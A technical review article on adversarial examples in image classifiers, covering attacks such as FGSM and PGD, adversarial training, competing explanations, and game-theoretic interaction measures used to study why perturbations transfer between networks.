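# Can high-order feature interactions explain why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples?

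## Adversarial examples and their first explanations, 2013 to 2019

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. For example, a change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a photograph. Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013, but *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found no consensus on the mechanism. One family of explanations, which mainly Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed since 2020, attributes the weakness to high-order interactions, meaning effects on the output that appear only when many parts of the input are present together. Several explanations already existed by then, and the best known of them does not require interactions.

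An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour, computes a score for every class, and picks the class with the highest score. The standard softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and intermediate results, until the loss is low on the training images. An attacker changes the image to raise the loss while keeping the weights fixed.

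The parts of an image can affect a classifier's score separately or jointly. Suppose a bird's eye raises the score for "bird" by 1 when the rest of the picture is blanked out, the beak alone also raises it by 1, and the two together raise it by 5. Their separate effects account for 2 of the 5, and the remaining 3 is their interaction.

### How attacks and adversarial training work

The change an attacker adds to an input is called the perturbation, and the definition of any attack includes a limit on its size. Usually, each pixel may change by at most epsilon. Pixels commonly have 256 brightness levels, and a typical epsilon is 8 levels, which papers write as 8/255 because they rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1. Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others hardly change. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that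 a classifier still gets right under attack, means little unless the reader knows both the limit and the attack.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They built them by running a slow optimisation on each image to look for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search worked on every network they studied, and it made the image network AlexNet label unrelated photographs "ostrich".

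A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single calculation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the full epsilon in that direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

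The formula uses only the signs of the gradient, so a pixel with a tiny gradient changes as much as one with a large gradient. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the images attacked with an epsilon of 0.25.

The PGD attack (projected gradient descent) takes many small steps where the older method takes one large one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard test. The attacker starts from a random point within the permitted range around the image, computes the gradient there, and moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel is now more than epsilon from its original value, the attacker moves it back to that limit. The attacker then repeats these steps from the new point, computing the gradient again each time so that the attack can change direction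 as the gradient changes.

Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. It looks for the weights that minimise the average of the worst loss any permitted perturbation can cause. In practice, for each batch of training images, the program runs the attack against the current network and then updates the weights on the attacked images, with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack and cut the error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large epsilon, a network can overfit to the narrow set of perturbations that one step produces and gain no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD itself gave more resistance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with an epsilon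 of 8 brightness levels. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images, which was 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training, and they called the result "still far from satisfactory".

### Too nonlinear or too linear

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that networks are too irregular, describing a network's output as a "highly nonlinear function of its input". They suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets", which are rare but spread so densely that one lies near almost every image, just as a rational number lies near every real number. This would explain why random noise seldom produces them. Noise strong enough to make digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while far smaller, deliberately chosen perturbations reduced it to zero.

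Their own tables fit the idea less well. They trained networks on two separate halves of the digit data, made perturbations against one network and enlarged them somewhat. The other network then misclassified 43% of the perturbed images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. It is hard to see why two irregular functions fitted to different data should have their pockets in the same places. Linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers and no such irregularity, were also fooled by perturbations about as large as those that fooled networks with two hidden layers. The average perturbation per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.062 for the linear classifiers and 0.058 and 0.065 for the networks.

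Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity rather than nonlinearity. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, an attacker can raise it by increasing each input with a positive weight by ε and decreasing each input with a negative weight by ε. These small changes add up, so with n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

A classifier that takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. If its weights have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and epsilon is 0.05, a twentieth of the brightness range, then changing one pixel by epsilon shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. When all 10,000 changes push the score in the same direction, they shift it by 5. When the sign of each change is random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is typically about √10,000 = 100 times a single shift, or 0.05. The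 aligned perturbation therefore has about a hundred times the effect of the random one, though both change every pixel by the same amount. If the correct class leads by 2 points, an aligned perturbation against it is enough to flip the answer, while a random one is too small.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave much like weighted sums, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train. Their one-step attack treats the loss as linear, and its success was part of their evidence. They also moved an image of a digit steadily along the attack direction and found one long stretch of wrong answers, where the theory of pockets would predict scattered ones. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both got an adversarial example wrong, they assigned it the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. That is consistent with the two models having learned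 similar weights from similar data, though Goodfellow and colleagues granted that this did not explain all the errors that transfer.

The argument has a gap even for linear classifiers. It holds the size of the weights fixed as the number of inputs grows, and it ignores the margin by which the correct class's score usually exceeds the others. If that margin also grows with the number of inputs, the extra inputs give the attacker no relative advantage. However, *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) reports that adversarial examples get easier to construct as images get larger, across many architectures. It leaves open whether this comes from high-dimensional geometry together with the data or from the way networks are built.

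The harder objection to the linear explanation is that the loss of a deep network is curved. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight path from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crosses many of the network's linear pieces, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around each image. The number of pieces does not measure how much the function bends, however, because neighbouring pieces may have almost the same slope. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points to a plainer sign of curvature, the advantage of PGD over a single step. With two classes and a linear score, further steps would not improve on the one-step attack. But the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD,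 a difference that comes from curvature.

So the linear explanation survives as part of an answer. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, still found enough in the linear case to work out an exact theory of when perturbations that preserve the true label succeed, and *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists local linearity among the explanations in use, beside fragile features and the geometry of decision boundaries. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) puts the limit well: linearity is what lets gradient attacks work, but it does not determine which directions are sensitive. (Its own candidate is superposition, a network's storing more features than it has dimensions.)

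### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function of the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network will pick up faint patterns that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily reverse. To test this, they took CIFAR-10 training images, perturbed each one until a standard network assigned it to another class, and relabelled it as that class. To a human, the new training set looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images when the new classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class was always changed to the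 same other class. Guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have carried information about the classes. This account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will find the same fragile patterns.

According to a footnote in the paper, adversarial examples may also have other causes, and later work supports this. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the relabelling result and then measured how many adversarial examples depend on fragile features. They trained four more copies of each network from different random starts and checked whether a perturbation also moved the copies' average output. If it hardly did, they counted the example as an "adversarial bug", a quirk of one set of weights. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks on a standard network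 were bugs at an epsilon of 3/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. If copies of a network learn the same features, fragile features therefore account for almost all successful attacks at the usual strength of 8/255 and a much smaller share at 3/255. The bugs look much like the pockets described in 2013. They occur where the loss curves sharply, and when Crawford and colleagues deliberately built examples that did not transfer, about 86% returned to the correct label under the small crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training.

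Crawford and colleagues also revisited training images that Ilyas and colleagues had built to keep only what an adversarially trained network responds to. Ordinary training on these images gave some robustness, but at 8/255 robust accuracy is only 2.0%, against 61.6% for adversarial training. This appears to be because the network finds new fragile features in the cleaned images, which counts against cleaning the data as a defense but not against fragile features as the explanation for vulnerability. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends that explanation to medical images, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that fragile features can mislead standard networks on unmodified photographs. These results don't establish how a network computes a fragile feature. The definition allows either a weighted sum of pixels or a more complex combination of them.

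### High image frequencies

Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies for broad patches of light and colour and high frequencies for fine detail. Adversarial perturbations often look like fine-grained noise, which suggested that networks depend on high frequencies that people barely notice. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) showed that this dependence is possible. Networks trained and tested on photographs containing only high frequencies exceeded 50% accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, using detail almost invisible to humans. But they rejected this dependence as a full explanation, because a standard network was sensitive to noise at every frequency except the very lowest. If a filter removes the high frequencies, an attacker can use others. They used this to explain why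 JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, had failed as a defense.

Later results also suggest that high frequencies are too narrow an explanation for adversarial examples, since the vulnerable band changes with the architecture. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) blurred adversarial images and then gradually restored the finer detail. The accuracy of convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbourhoods, rose to about 40%, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies returned. In vision transformers, which relate patches from all over the image, low and middle frequencies already caused much of the loss in accuracy. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) confined PGD to either low or high frequencies in attacks on models that combine images and text, and both versions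 worked. The high-frequency explanation still has practical uses. For example, *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) draws on it to design attacks that transfer between models.

### What is left for interactions to explain

The classifier in the worked example has no interactions. Each pixel adds its weight times its value, so an eye and a beak together contribute exactly the sum of their separate effects. A faint perturbation still moves the score by 5. Interactions therefore cannot be necessary for vulnerability, and an explanation based on them has to make a narrower claim, perhaps that they make deep networks more fragile than sums alone would, or that they are the part of the score that attacks disturb most. PGD's advantage over a single-step attack leaves some room for such a claim, because it depends on the score being nonlinear,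 which a weighted sum is not. But a score can be nonlinear in a single pixel without any two pixels interacting, so this advantage does not by itself show that interactions play a role.

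## Measuring how a classifier combines regions

Testing whether interactions make deep networks vulnerable to adversarial examples requires a way to measure those interactions. Zhang's group took its measure from cooperative game theory, the study of how players who earn a reward together should share it. Here the players are regions of the input, and the reward is the classifier's score. A region can be a pixel, a square patch of an image or a column of a table.

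### Masked scores and Shapley values

Let N be the set of all n regions, and let S be any subset of N. The masked score v(S) is the classifier's score when the regions in S are left unchanged and every other region is replaced with a neutral baseline value, usually that region's average over many inputs. The score for the whole input is v(N), and the score with everything masked is v(∅). Because each region is either visible or masked, the method doesn't measure how the score changes as one pixel gradually brightens.

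The Shapley value divides the score among the regions. Imagine revealing the regions one at a time in a random order and noting how much the score changes when region i appears. The average change over all possible orders is the Shapley value of i:

φ(i) = Σ over S not containing i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factor in front is the share of all orderings in which exactly the regions in S come before i. In the earlier bird example, the eye and the beak each scored 1 alone, the two together scored 5, and a blank picture scored 0. The eye adds 1 if it appears first and 4 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.5. The beak's is the same, and the two add up to 5, because Shapley values always add up to v(N) − v(∅). But they split the interaction between the regions, so a value of 2.5 doesn't show whether the eye contributed it alone or only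 in combination with other regions.

### The interaction of a pair at each order

The Shapley interaction index recovers that information for a pair of regions. It is the Shapley value of one region when the other is always visible, minus its Shapley value when the other is always masked. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derives such indices from a few axioms. Under one axiom, a "dummy" player, who adds the same amount to any group they join, has no interactions.

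The calculation starts from a single context, meaning a set S of other regions that are visible while the program tests the pair i and j:

Δv(i, j, S) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This is what i adds when j is visible, minus what i adds when j is masked. In the bird example with no context, it is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3.

The interaction between two regions can change depending on which other regions are visible. Suppose a third region, the wing, scores 4 by itself, 5 with either the eye or the beak, and 7 with both. With the wing visible, the interaction of eye and beak is 7 − 5 − 5 + 4 = 1. The eye and the beak reinforce each other less because the wing already provides much of the evidence that the image shows a bird. The interaction index averages the cases with and without the wing and gives 2, which hides the difference between them.

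*Technical Note* (2020) and *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (2020), both from Zhang's group, therefore split the index by context size. The multi-order interaction I(m) of a pair is the average of Δv over all contexts of exactly m other regions. The order m runs from 0, when all other regions are masked, to n − 2, when all of them are visible. For the eye and beak, I(0) is 3 and I(1) is 1. The Shapley interaction index is the unweighted average of I(m) over all n − 1 orders.

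Despite the name, a high-order interaction in this sense is still between two regions, and every pair of regions has one. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) states explicitly that low and high orders describe the same pair under different contexts, not different pairs. *MogaNet* (2022), which uses the measure to guide the design of an image network, similarly describes order as the "scale of context".

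A positive I(m) means the two regions reinforce each other, as the eye and beak do, and a negative I(m) means they partly duplicate or oppose each other. In *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2021) interpret a value near zero as meaning the regions are independent. This interpretation is safe only at orders 0 and n − 2, where there is a single context. At the orders between, a pair could interact strongly in every context and still average zero if the positive and negative effects cancel.

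### Adding the interactions back up to the output

The multi-order interactions account for the whole score once the effects of single regions are included. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, prove that

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ over i of [ v({i}) − v(∅) ] + Σ over i ≠ j and m of [ (n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)) ] · I(m)(i, j)

The last sum counts each pair twice, once as (i, j) and once as (j, i). The result holds for any function of n regions, each either visible or masked, so it does not depend on how a neural network works.

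Two small functions of four regions show how the measure works. The first, a logical AND, outputs 1 if all four regions are visible and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 1 whenever regions 1 and 2 are both visible, regardless of regions 3 and 4.

| Function | Pair | I(0) | I(1) | I(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of all four regions | every pair | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND of regions 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
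| AND of regions 1 and 2 | every other pair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first function, a pair of regions interacts only when the other two are present, which is the single context of order 2. In the second, regions 1 and 2 interact equally in every context. With n = 4, the weights for orders 0, 1 and 2 are 3/12, 2/12 and 1/12. The first function has 12 ordered pairs that each contribute 1/12, for a total of 1. The second has only two, (1, 2) and (2, 1), but each contributes 3/12 + 2/12 + 1/12 = 1/2, so the total is also 1. Both totals match the output because no region has an effect alone in either function.

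The highest orders carry the smallest weights. With 256 regions, a common number in these experiments, the weight is 1/256 at order 0 and 1/65,280 at order 254. A change of a given size in the interactions therefore moves the output 255 times less at order 254 than at order 0, and 21 times less at order 243, which is about 95% of n. So a graph of I(m) that climbs steeply at the right-hand edge can greatly overstate how much of the output comes from the highest orders. Ren and colleagues report both weighted and unweighted values, which helps correct that impression and may be why they report both.

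They also suggest that the single-region terms can usually be ignored, since one pixel or patch has little effect by itself. But there are n of these terms, and their small effects add up. In an additive model, whose score is a sum of contributions from single regions, these terms make up the entire difference between v(N) and v(∅). Counting only interactions would therefore miss the 5-point shift that a faint perturbation caused in the 10,000-pixel classifier.

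### Patterns of a given size

A different measure, the Harsanyi dividend, assigns an effect to each set of regions instead of to pairs. It is the part of the score that appears only when every region in the set is visible, after subtracting the effects of all smaller sets within it:

U(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

For a set of two regions, this is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which equals the pair's interaction at order 0. For larger sets, the alternating signs prevent double counting. The AND of all four regions has only one nonzero dividend, U = 1 for the full set. The AND of regions 1 and 2 also has only one, U = 1 for {1, 2}.

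Many papers also call the number of regions in the set its "order". For example, *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines the order of an interaction this way. Pattern size is a better name, because it isn't the same quantity as m. With four regions, the AND of regions 1 and 2 has a pattern size of 2, the smallest an interaction can have, but it appears at full strength at m = 2, the highest order available.

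The two measures are related because a pattern contributes to a pair's interaction in every context that contains the rest of the pattern. At order m, each pattern that includes i and j is therefore weighted by the chance that m randomly chosen regions include all its other members. With 256 regions, a two-region pattern counts fully at every order. A three-region pattern counts about half at order 128 and 96% at order 243, while a ten-region pattern counts 0.4% and 70% at those orders. At order 254, every pattern counts fully.

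I(m) therefore excludes large patterns at low m but includes both small and large ones at high m. A large I(m) at high m may come from a few patterns that span the whole image or from many that each involve two patches. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula that connects the sum of a pair's I(m) over all orders to its dividends, but that sum does not show which kind of pattern produced a high value at a single order.

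Calculating every dividend becomes impractical as the number of regions grows, because n regions have 2ⁿ subsets. Deng and colleagues calculated every dividend for networks trained on tables with 10 and 12 columns, which meant 1,024 and 4,096 subsets per input. They found that most dividends were close to zero. The same calculation is impossible for 256 image patches.

A second difficulty is that some simple rules have complicated dividends. For example, a logical OR of four regions outputs 1 if any of them is visible, yet all 15 nonempty sets of regions have a dividend of 1 or −1, including the set of all four. Its multi-order interactions are −1 at order 0 and 0 at every higher order, because once one region is visible, revealing others doesn't change the output.

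Zhang and colleagues deal with this by allowing both AND and OR patterns. A model made of such patterns reproduces the network's output on all 2ⁿ masked versions of an input. It has enough adjustable terms to do the same for any function, so the exact match is not evidence that the network itself computes with these patterns. The stronger evidence is that few of the terms are large. According to a theorem they cite, the number of non-negligible patterns in a well-trained network grows roughly in proportion to the number of regions, not exponentially. Even so, the split between AND and OR is not unique. Their program chooses the split with the fewest large terms, so the reported patterns partly reflect a preference for short explanations.

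### What an average over pairs measures

Papers on adversarial examples usually report I(m) as an average over many pairs and many images, because a single pair in a single image provides little information. This averaging removes more information than one might expect.

Let V(s) be the mean score when s randomly chosen regions are visible. Now choose a random context S of m regions and a random pair i, j from the rest. The context is a random set of m regions, so v(S) averages V(m). Adding i makes it a random set of m + 1 regions, and so does adding j instead, so both of those terms average V(m + 1). Adding both makes it a random set of m + 2. The average of Δv is therefore

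average I(m) = V(m + 2) − 2V(m + 1) + V(m)

The right-hand side is the mean gain from revealing one more region, minus the mean gain from revealing the region before it. This difference is the curvature of the score as regions are revealed. The average interaction is positive if each new region adds more than the last, and negative if each adds less.

Ren and colleagues prove that a region's average interaction with all others at order m equals the change in its mean contribution when the context grows from m to m + 1 regions. Averaging this equality over all regions gives the identity. In their 2021 paper, Deng and colleagues write the mean masked score as a weighted sum of average interactions, which is the same relation summed twice.

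In both worked examples, the curvature of V matches the average interaction at each order. For the AND of all four regions, V is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 as the number of visible regions goes from 0 to 4, and its curvature is 0, 0, 1. For the AND of regions 1 and 2, V is the chance that a random selection includes both of them, which is 0, 0, 1/6, 1/2, 1. Its curvature is 1/6 at every order, which equals the average interaction because two of the twelve ordered pairs have a value of 1 and the rest have 0.

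The identity also explains why the weights in the decomposition fall as the order increases. The order-0 interaction changes the gain from the second region, and every later gain builds on that one, so this interaction counts n − 1 times. The interaction at order n − 2 affects only the gain from the last region, so it counts once.

The average interaction does not show which regions interact. Suppose a function has six weak patterns, one for each pair of its four regions, and each adds 1/6 when both regions are visible. This function has the same V as the AND of regions 1 and 2, so its average interaction is also 1/6 at every order, and the average cannot distinguish one concentrated pattern from six scattered ones. The average can also be zero at every order even though two pairs interact strongly, as in a function that adds 1 when regions 1 and 2 are visible and subtracts 1 when regions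 3 and 4 are.

This makes a curve of average signed I(m) much less specific than its name suggests. The same curve can be computed without choosing any pairs, from the mean score as random patches of an image are revealed. The curve still describes the classifier, but a fall in high-order interactions then means that the score responds differently to the last few patches, which does not by itself show that some complex combination of parts stopped working.

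Some papers, including one by Cheng and colleagues, avoid the cancellation between pairs by averaging the absolute value of I(m). Deng and colleagues also used this average to find that networks encode few middle-order interactions. The identity doesn't apply to absolute values, so this version detects the two opposing patterns in the last example. But random error no longer cancels. If a pair's true interaction is zero but the estimate is sometimes slightly above zero and sometimes slightly below, the average absolute value is positive.

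### Regions, samples and baselines

An ImageNet photograph usually enters a network as 224 by 224 pixels, and the total of 50,176 is far too many for this calculation. Ren and colleagues divide the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, so n is 256 and each patch is 14 pixels wide. Cheng and colleagues use a 32 by 32 grid, which gives 1,024 regions. Each patch counts as a single region, so this method does not detect interactions between pixels in the same patch. The same value of m also covers different amounts of the picture on different grids, so papers usually give the order as a fraction of n.

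Even an image divided into only 256 patches has 32,640 pairs of patches, and at middle orders each pair has far too many contexts to enumerate. Ren and colleagues therefore sample 200 pairs per image and 100 contexts per pair at each order. Each context requires scoring four masked versions of the image, so one image needs up to 80,000 runs of the network for each order.

Deng and colleagues use the same sample sizes on images but choose only pairs of patches within two patches of each other, because they expect neighbours to interact most. Their results therefore describe only nearby patches. In 2021 they also checked how much the estimates vary between repeated samples. The typical difference was below 5% of the measured strength when they redrew the contexts and below 10% when they redrew the pairs. The estimates are repeatable, but repetition cannot reveal the upward bias of absolute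 values, because it affects every repetition in the same way.

Measured effects depend on the baseline. If the baseline is the average colour, a patch that matches it has a measured effect of zero, because masking the patch changes nothing. The choice of baseline can also turn interaction into individual effect, even when the function and the input stay the same. Suppose a score is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of 0, neither input has any effect alone, and their interaction accounts for the whole output of 1. With a baseline of 0.5, the fully masked score is 0.25, each input alone adds 0.25, and the interaction adds the remaining 0.25.

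Ren and colleagues repeated their measurements on attacked images for one network, ResNet-18, using zeros instead of averages as the baseline, and reached the same overall conclusion. This makes it less likely that the conclusion depends on the choice between these two baselines, but both produce masked images that look unlike the photographs the network was trained on. At low orders, the network receives an almost uniform image with a few isolated patches, and its score may be a poor guide to how it uses the same patches in a complete photograph.

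### Probability, log odds and raw scores

The remaining choice is which output to use as v. Ren and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to a class, usually the correct one. Deng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that probability. Converting the raw class scores to either output can create interactions that the raw scores do not contain.

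Suppose a linear classifier has two classes and its input has four regions. Each region adds 3 to the correct class's lead over the other, independently of the rest, so the lead has no interactions at any order. If the lead is −6 when the input is fully masked, it rises to −3, 0, 3 and 6 as the regions appear. The log probability, however, rises by about 3 for the first region and by only 0.05 for the last, because a probability close to 1 can barely increase. Every pair of regions therefore has a negative interaction in the log probability.

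| Lead with every region masked | I(0) | I(1) | I(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −0.60 | −1.71 | −0.60 |
| −9 | −0.04 | −0.60 | −1.71 |

The second row shows the same classifier with a constant 3 subtracted from its lead. It still combines regions in the same way, but its strongest interactions have moved from the middle order to the highest. These interactions occur where the classifier goes from uncertain to confident, so any change that makes it need more regions to become confident shifts them to higher orders.

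With two classes, log odds solve the problem because they equal the correct class's lead in raw score, so a linear classifier shows no interactions of any order. With more classes, log odds can show interactions even when the raw scores are additive. Suppose three classes all start with a raw score of 0. One region adds 2 to the score of the first wrong class, and another adds 2 to the score of the second. The raw scores are again purely additive, but the log odds of the correct class are −0.69 with both regions masked, −2.13 with either one visible and −2.69 with both visible. The interaction is −2.69 + 2.13 + 2.13 − 0.69, or about 0.87 before rounding. With the 1,000 classes common in ImageNet classifiers, a linear classifier is sure to show no interactions only if v is a raw class score or the difference between two of them.

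## Interactions within the perturbation and transfer between networks, 2020 to 2022

Zhang's group first used interactions to explain attacks when it studied transferability, the tendency of a perturbation made against one network to fool another. An attacker who cannot inspect the target network can build the perturbation on another, the source network, and hope that it transfers. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* that a perturbation transfers less well the more its parts depend on one another.

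### Interactions between parts of a perturbation

The players here are units of the perturbation, not regions of the image. A unit is the change to one pixel or, in most of the experiments, to one square of a 16 by 16 grid. Let Ω be the set of all n units. To score a subset S, the program adds only the changes in S to the image x and leaves the rest of the image as it was. The utility of S is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct class y:

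v(S) = max over y′ ≠ y of h_y′(x + δ(S)) − h_y(x + δ(S))

where h is the raw score of a class and δ(S) is the part of the perturbation in S. A positive utility means that the network gives the wrong answer.

Unlike masking, this set-up leaves an ordinary patch of the photograph where a unit is absent, so the network never has to score a mostly grey image. It also uses raw scores, which avoids the distortion from converting scores to probabilities. Taking the maximum over wrong classes can still create interactions from additive raw scores, as log odds did with three classes. If two wrong classes start with equal scores and each of two units raises a different one by 2, the utility rises by 2 with either unit or with both, so their interaction is −2.

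The interaction of two units is their Shapley interaction index, and its average over all pairs has a short form:

average I = 1/(n − 1) · average over i of [ v(Ω) − v(Ω∖{i}) − v({i}) + v(∅) ]

The first two terms give what unit i adds when every other unit is present, and the last two subtract what it adds alone. With 256 units, the calculation takes 514 runs of the network. The formula also follows from averaging the earlier identity for I(m) over all orders, because the intermediate terms cancel. The average therefore doesn't separate low-order interactions from high-order ones.

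An attacker can fool a linear classifier without any interactions, so this measure can help explain why some perturbations transfer better than others, but not why a network can be fooled at all. If anything, the claim of Wang and colleagues fits the linear explanation of 2014, because the perturbations that transfer best would be those whose small effects simply add up.

### Why many-step attacks might transfer worse

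Xie and colleagues reported in 2019 that many-step attacks transfer worse than single-step attacks. Wang and colleagues proved, with several approximations, that many-step attacks also produce larger interactions. They took strong cooperation between units as a sign that the perturbation had overfitted to the source network, and so proposed that interactions and transferability are negatively correlated.

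A loss with two inputs shows why extra steps create interactions. Suppose changes δ₁ and δ₂ raise the loss by δ₁ + δ₁δ₂, so the second change matters only if the first is present. The gradient at the start is (1, 0), so a single step of size 2 gives the perturbation (2, 0), which raises the loss by 2 with no interaction. With two steps of size 1, the first reaches (1, 0), where the gradient is (1, 1), and the second reaches (2, 1). This raises the loss by 4, of which 2 comes from the interaction term δ₁δ₂. A one-step perturbation of the same Euclidean length would raise the loss by only 2.24.

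For a real network, the proof approximates the loss using its gradient and its matrix of second derivatives, H. The interaction of units a and b is then about δ_a·H_ab·δ_b. Each step after the first adds a term proportional to H times the gradient, which, according to the proof, increases the interactions on average.

The proof leaves out the sign function and the size limit that practical attacks use, and it matches the sizes of the two perturbations only roughly. It also assumes that the higher powers of H can be ignored because its entries are small. Wang and colleagues checked the entries on CIFAR-10 networks, but small entries don't guarantee that the higher powers are negligible when there are thousands of inputs. If all the entries of a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix were 0.001, those of its square would be about 0.003 and those of its cube about 0.009. Real second derivatives have mixed signs,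 so the growth should be much slower, but the check doesn't rule out growth. Direct measurements on ImageNet photographs provide some separate support for the conclusion, since they also showed larger interactions in many-step perturbations of equal size.

The observation about transfer also holds, with a qualification. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked ResNet-50 with an epsilon of 16/255 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on other networks. Going from one step to ten raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 49.2% to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, from 54.6% to 36.5%. With momentum, which carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, the ten-step attack had a success rate of 57.9% on VGG-16. Many steps therefore need not harm transfer, and any explanation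 has to account for what momentum changes.

### Correlation and the interaction penalty

Wang and colleagues tested the correlation by attacking ImageNet photographs using two ResNets and two DenseNets, which are families of convolutional networks, and transferring the perturbations from each family to the other. They varied the form and strength of the attack's penalty on perturbation size, but stopped every attack when the perturbation reached the same Euclidean length. The average interaction on the source network correlated negatively with the gain in the wrong class's lead on the target network.

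Each data point was an average over all the test images for one setting of the attack, so the correlation is across settings. It doesn't show that, among perturbations made with the same setting, those with stronger interactions transfer worse. Changing the penalty on size also changes how the attack distributes the perturbation over the image, which could itself affect transfer.

A more direct test is to reduce the interactions on purpose. Their interaction-reduced attack maximises

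loss − λ · average I

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With 100 steps and an epsilon of 16/255, it transferred much better than PGD:

| Source | Target | PGD | PGD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | VGG-16 | 66.6% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-34 | DenseNet-201 | 65.4% | 86.0% |
| DenseNet-201 | Inception-v4 | 37.6% | 63.0% |
| ResNet-34 | Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 9.8% | 29.8% |

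Most of the other gains were also above 10 percentage points, and success rose with λ. But the penalty lowered success on DenseNet-201 from 96.8% to 94.0% when the attack used three other networks as sources at once.

The same paper gives the average interaction and transfer results for two existing transfer methods. The VR attack averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the SGM attack relies more on connections that skip layers. On all four source networks, both had smaller interactions than PGD and transferred better. But between the two methods, the one with smaller interactions transferred better in only 18 of 26 combinations of source and target. On ResNet-152, SGM had an average interaction of 0.037 against 0.270 for VR, yet VR transferred better to four of the six targets. So the measure separates weak transfer attacks from strong ones more reliably than it ranks the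 strong ones.

### Extending the claim to twelve methods

Two years later, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, argued that a dozen existing methods all work by reducing interactions. The methods have little else in common. One uses momentum, another takes its gradients from an adversarially trained source model, and a third disturbs important features in a middle layer. The strength of the argument varies by method. Some cases have formal proofs, but the case for SGM relies on its resemblance to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. For one other method, the paper concludes only that smaller interactions are "very likely".

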